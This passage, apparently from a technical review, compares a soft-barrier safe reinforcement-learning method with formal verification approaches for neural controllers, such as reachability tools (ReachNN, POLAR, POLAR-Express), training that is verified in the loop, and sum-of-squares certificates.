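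Without such comparisons, it's hard to tell what produced the cartpole result, because the soft-barrier method has both a barrier and a learned model, and the baselines have neither. Training a policy with the same model but an ordinary cumulative cost would show how much the barrier contributes. In later work with camera images, Zhan and colleagues compare their method with existing model-based ones and report fewer safety violations during training and similar reward. But that method uses a different barrier loss and a different model, so the comparison doesn't establish what produced the cartpole result.

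## How the method relates to reachability analysis and formal certificates

When the user knows a system's equations, software can prove a property for every state instead of testing it at samples, which gives stronger assurance than the soft-barrier method. Huang worked on such proofs before and alongside the soft-barrier paper. The right tool depends on whether the user has the full equations, only their general form, or only recorded runs.

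### Known equations and a random start

*Probabilistic safety verification of stochastic hybrid systems using barrier certificates* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2017) bounds the probability that a hybrid system ever reaches its unsafe region. Such a system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as when a thermostat turns on a heater. The user must know the polynomial equations and inequalities that govern the system. Only the starting state is random, with a known distribution. Optimising over barrier certificates gives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe, for runs of any length.

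Randomness is easier to handle when it affects only the starting state. If the equations then determine the rest of the run, each starting state is either safe or unsafe, and the safety probability is the chance of drawing a safe one. Suppose the starting position is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A proof that covers every start below 2 then gives a safety probability of at least 97.7%. The soft-barrier method allows fresh noise at every step, so its fourth condition concerns an expected value. But if its rocket and drone tests had no such noise, as their cited equations suggest, they resemble the 2017 problem more closely than the paper's title implies.

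### Enclosing a neural controller

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state a system can reach within a given time. If that set does not touch the unsafe region, no run from any allowed start can fail within that time. This guarantee is deterministic but covers only the period analysed, whereas a valid barrier covers runs of any length. No algorithm can decide reachability exactly for nonlinear systems in general, so the tools compute an enclosure, a larger set certain to contain the true one.

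In these systems, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action until the next reading. For each interval, a tool first encloses all the actions the network could output for the current set of states, then all the motion those actions could produce before the next reading. The set of states at the end of the interval becomes the starting set for the next.

Plain intervals do this badly because they discard the link between state and action. Suppose the state x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the controller's action is −0.5x, which the system adds to the state. The next state is 0.5x, which lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Interval arithmetic treats the action as any number between −0.55 and −0.45, whatever the state, and returns 0.35 to 0.65. After ten steps, the true range is about 0.0002 wide, while the computed interval is 11.5 wide.

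Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, keep the link by replacing the network κ with a polynomial P and an error bound ε:

κ(x) lies within P(x) ± ε for every state x in the current set.

P is a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average of the network's outputs at evenly spaced points. For one input between 0 and 1 and degree d, it is

P(x) = Σ κ(k/d) · C(d, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(d−k), summed over k = 0, …, d,

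where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. This works for any network whose output changes by at most some constant L per unit of input, including networks that mix several activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside the neurons).

To find ε, ReachNN divides the current set into small cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each. It then takes the largest difference and adds L times the diagonal of a cell. The samples can support a proof because L limits how much the network's output can change between them. The soft-barrier method also tests its barrier at sampled states, but it makes no allowance for the states in between.

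The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For a set with sides 0.1 long, an L of 2 and a maximum allowance of 0.01, ReachNN's rule requires 841 cells for two inputs and about 13.8 billion for six.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this growth by going through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron's activation function has a single input, so the tool only has to approximate one-dimensional curves. For example, the ReLU function returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs z between −1 and 1, it stays within 0.25 of the line z/2 + 0.25. POLAR combines such approximations into a Taylor model, a polynomial in the system's starting state plus an interval for the remaining error. In the interval example above, the polynomial for the state is x and the polynomial for the action is −0.5x, so their sum is exactly 0.5x and the enclosure shrinks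 as it should.

The error intervals can still grow unnecessarily. When a square is turned by 45 degrees, the upright box that encloses it must be √2 times as wide as the square. Eight such turns bring the square back to where it began, but a method that draws a new box after each turn, and then turns that box, ends with one 16 times as wide. The layers of a network apply linear transformations of this kind. POLAR therefore keeps the original error interval, multiplies the transformations together, and computes a box only at the end.

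### A benchmark and the answer "unknown"

*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) adds a tighter enclosure for ReLU and spreads the computation over several processor threads. The hardest benchmark in the paper is a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. POLAR-Express proved the required property in about 529 seconds. None of the six other tools in the comparison produced a proof. One ran for almost five hours without completing the first control step, and another completed 25 steps before its enclosure grew too large to be useful.

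This result weakens one argument for the soft-barrier method. The drone used with that method has 13 state variables, only one more than the quadrotor, so the system's size alone is not a reason to give up on a proof. But POLAR-Express has an easier task in other respects, because it checks a finished controller against known equations with no random noise.

The tool returns "unknown" when an enclosure overlaps the unsafe region, because the system may be able to fail or the enclosure may just be too loose. It also returns "unknown" when the user wants to prove that the system reaches a goal and the enclosure does not fit inside the goal. In one ReachNN benchmark, a two-variable system had to reach a small rectangle within 35 steps. Huang and colleagues proved this for three controllers, but the result for a fourth, which used the tanh activation function, was unknown. POLAR-Express later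 proved the same property in 1.6 seconds for a tanh controller of the same size. An "unknown" is therefore weak evidence that a controller is unsafe.

Random noise makes an "unknown" result more likely. The soft-barrier method's model uses normally distributed noise, which is unbounded, so almost any state is reachable with some tiny probability. To avoid this problem, a user can assume that every noise component stays within five standard deviations. With 13 components and 100 steps, the probability that any component exceeds this limit at any step is below 0.08%, which the user adds to the failure probability. The enclosure must then allow for the worst combination of noise at every step, which may make it too loose to prove anything.

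With that limit on the noise, a user could also try reachability analysis on a policy already trained with the soft-barrier method. POLAR accepts systems described by step-by-step equations, and the learned model has that form. A successful run would prove that the model stays safe for the period analysed, but the user would still have to account for the difference between the model and the real system.

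### Verification during training

Controllers trained without regard to verification often end in "unknown", even when they perform well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, respond with an approach they call design-while-verify. Huang is one of the five authors. The method computes a reachable set for the current controller and measures how far that set is from the unsafe region, or how much the two overlap. It also measures how close the set comes to the goal. To decide how to change the controller's weights θ, it shifts them by a small amount p in both directions and computes a reachable set for each version. For a safety distance d, the estimated gradient is

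( d(θ + p) − d(θ − p) ) / 2p.

Training stops when the verifier confirms that the system avoids the unsafe region and reaches the goal.

In one test, a car approaches a slower car ahead. The method found a verified linear controller after about 60 updates. DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, took about 13,600 iterations. Its controller stayed safe from 99.8% of 500 random starts, but the enclosure grew so large after about 10 steps that the verification result was "unknown". The other test, an oscillator with two state variables, used a network with only two hidden neurons. Training took about 55 updates of about 86 seconds each, or nearly 80 minutes. With a tighter analysis, it took about 40 updates of 115 seconds each, so the total time was almost the same.

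Wang and colleagues could not use this approach to train a neural network for the whole car task. The controller had to react sharply, which made ReachNN's enclosure so loose that small changes to the weights did not affect it. They instead used a network for the first 6 steps and a linear controller for the next 50.

More recently, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) computed the gradient directly in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, using bounds that standard software can differentiate with respect to the controller's weights. On the oscillator, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for a method that, like design-while-verify, estimates gradients numerically. They also trained a controller for a quadrotor with six state variables to avoid two obstacles, and the enclosure confirmed that it avoids both for all 20 steps.

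Their loss function includes the volume of the enclosure. In one comparison, giving this term more weight made the bounds much tighter but barely changed the vehicle's behaviour. Another term encourages the enclosure to settle near the goal. In one test, the set at step 23 lay entirely inside the set at step 22, which proves that the system can never leave the step-22 set once it has entered, so a finite calculation can support a guarantee with no time limit. These terms are only penalties, so training can still produce a controller that fails the final check. The user must also know the system's equations throughout.

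### A known form with unknown parameters

*Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* covers systems whose equations are known but whose parameters are not all known exactly. A car manufacturer may know a steering system this way, for example. The user supplies a range for each unknown parameter, along with equations that are polynomial or can be made polynomial by a change of variables. Training then estimates the parameters, improves the controller and searches for a certificate at the same time.

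The certificate is also a polynomial, so it can be checked exactly. For example, x² − 2x + 2 cannot be negative because it equals (x − 1)² + 1. To prove the certificate's conditions, the method searches for similar sums of squares by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. The proof covers every state, so the method needs no samples.

For most controllers the program has no solution at first. Wang and colleagues therefore introduce a slack variable c, the amount by which the constraints may miss their targets. The lower level of the problem finds the smallest possible c, and the upper level adjusts the controller to maximise

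V − λc²,

where V is the expected reward and λ is a weight that rises during training. If c is positive, its gradient shows how to change the controller to bring a certificate closer. If c reaches 0, the certificate is valid and training stops. The soft-barrier objective has the same structure, with the failure bound η in place of c, but its training has no comparable point at which a solver confirms the result.

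The method found certificates for four systems with two to six state variables. Only two of the certificates were for safety, one for a two-variable system and one for a four-variable model of a car keeping its lane. For the six-variable system, which controls the orientation of a rigid body, the method found a certificate for stability, which means that the state stays near its target. The comparison method trained a controller and searched for a certificate at each iteration but did not use failed searches as feedback. It found only one certificate, for the stability of the lane-keeping system.

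All the controllers were simple formulas rather than neural networks. The calculations also grow quickly with the number of variables. Proving that a degree-6 polynomial is a sum of squares involves a matrix with 630 distinct entries for 4 variables and 157,080 for 13, according to the paper's formula. A version based on linear programming needs less computation and scales better. It could handle certificates of degree 5 and 6 for the six-variable system, where the semidefinite program ran out of time.

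The proof also applies only to the estimated parameters. In the experiments the estimates always converged to the true values, but Wang and colleagues cannot guarantee that they will. They point out that if the error has a known limit, it could be treated as a disturbance and included in the proof. Doing so is much easier for two uncertain coefficients than for a neural network that has learned all of the dynamics.

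### Unverified neural certificates

In the same paper, the group criticises neural certificates that researchers test on samples but do not formally verify. This criticism refers to a list of related work on neural certificates that includes the soft-barrier paper itself, and it is justified in that case.

The soft-barrier method does not need the system's equations. It can learn random dynamics and train a neural policy for a system with 13 state variables, more than any system the group's formal method handled. However, the formal method's largest safety result is a proof for a system with four variables, while the soft-barrier method's results for the 13-variable system are an estimated safety probability and a count of failures in simulation.

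Other researchers have tried to combine neural certificates with proofs. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) write that methods which learn certificates from data without verifying them "cannot provide rigorous guarantees". They train a certificate for a spacecraft controller, then check its conditions with neural network verification software. For complicated tasks, they train a series of certificates, each covering part of the problem. The system's dynamics are known and have no random noise, so the certificate's value has to fall at every step rather than on average.

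They also fix the certificate's value throughout the unsafe region, so the condition on that region holds regardless of training. The soft-barrier method could do the same, because its user knows the unsafe region. Its network's output never reaches 1, but the barrier could be set to exactly 1 there. The fourth condition would then have to hold with this higher value in nearby states.

For random dynamics, a user could check a soft barrier and its learned model over a grid of states, like the verifier for logarithmic certificates described in the section on training. But with 13 state variables, even 10 cells per variable would give 10 trillion cells, so this is realistic only for small systems or with a much coarser grid for most variables.

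### Camera images and unknown hazards

The group's follow-up paper moves further from formal proof. Zhan and colleagues no longer require smooth dynamics or an unsafe region known in advance, as the soft-barrier method did. The policy receives small colour images from a camera on the robot. A detector labels each state the robot visits as safe or unsafe, and a network learns to predict these labels from the compressed images. The robot therefore has to enter some unsafe states to learn what they look like.

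The follow-up also changes the barrier condition. The soft-barrier method uses the barrier's expected value at the next state, as the supermartingale proof requires, while the follow-up uses the barrier's value at the expected next state. Suppose a robot's next step takes it one metre left or right with equal probability, and there is a hazard on each side. The expected position is between the hazards and looks safe, although both outcomes are unsafe. The group adds random variation to the expected state during training, which can expose such cases, but the definition does not bound the probability of failure.

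Zhan and colleagues tested the method on six Safety Gym tasks against two other model-based methods, LAMBDA and Safe-SLAC. Its policies had fewer violations than both on every task. It also had fewer violations over the whole of training on all but one task. Violations during training matter if the robot is learning in the real world. The method took one million steps on most tasks, compared with ten million for model-free methods. Its rewards were usually similar or better, but the model-free methods earned more on a task where the robot pushes a box that blocks much of its view.

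These gains are useful to someone who has only a camera and can tolerate some failures. The group says violations are unavoidable in this setting, partly because a single forward-facing camera shows only part of the robot's surroundings.
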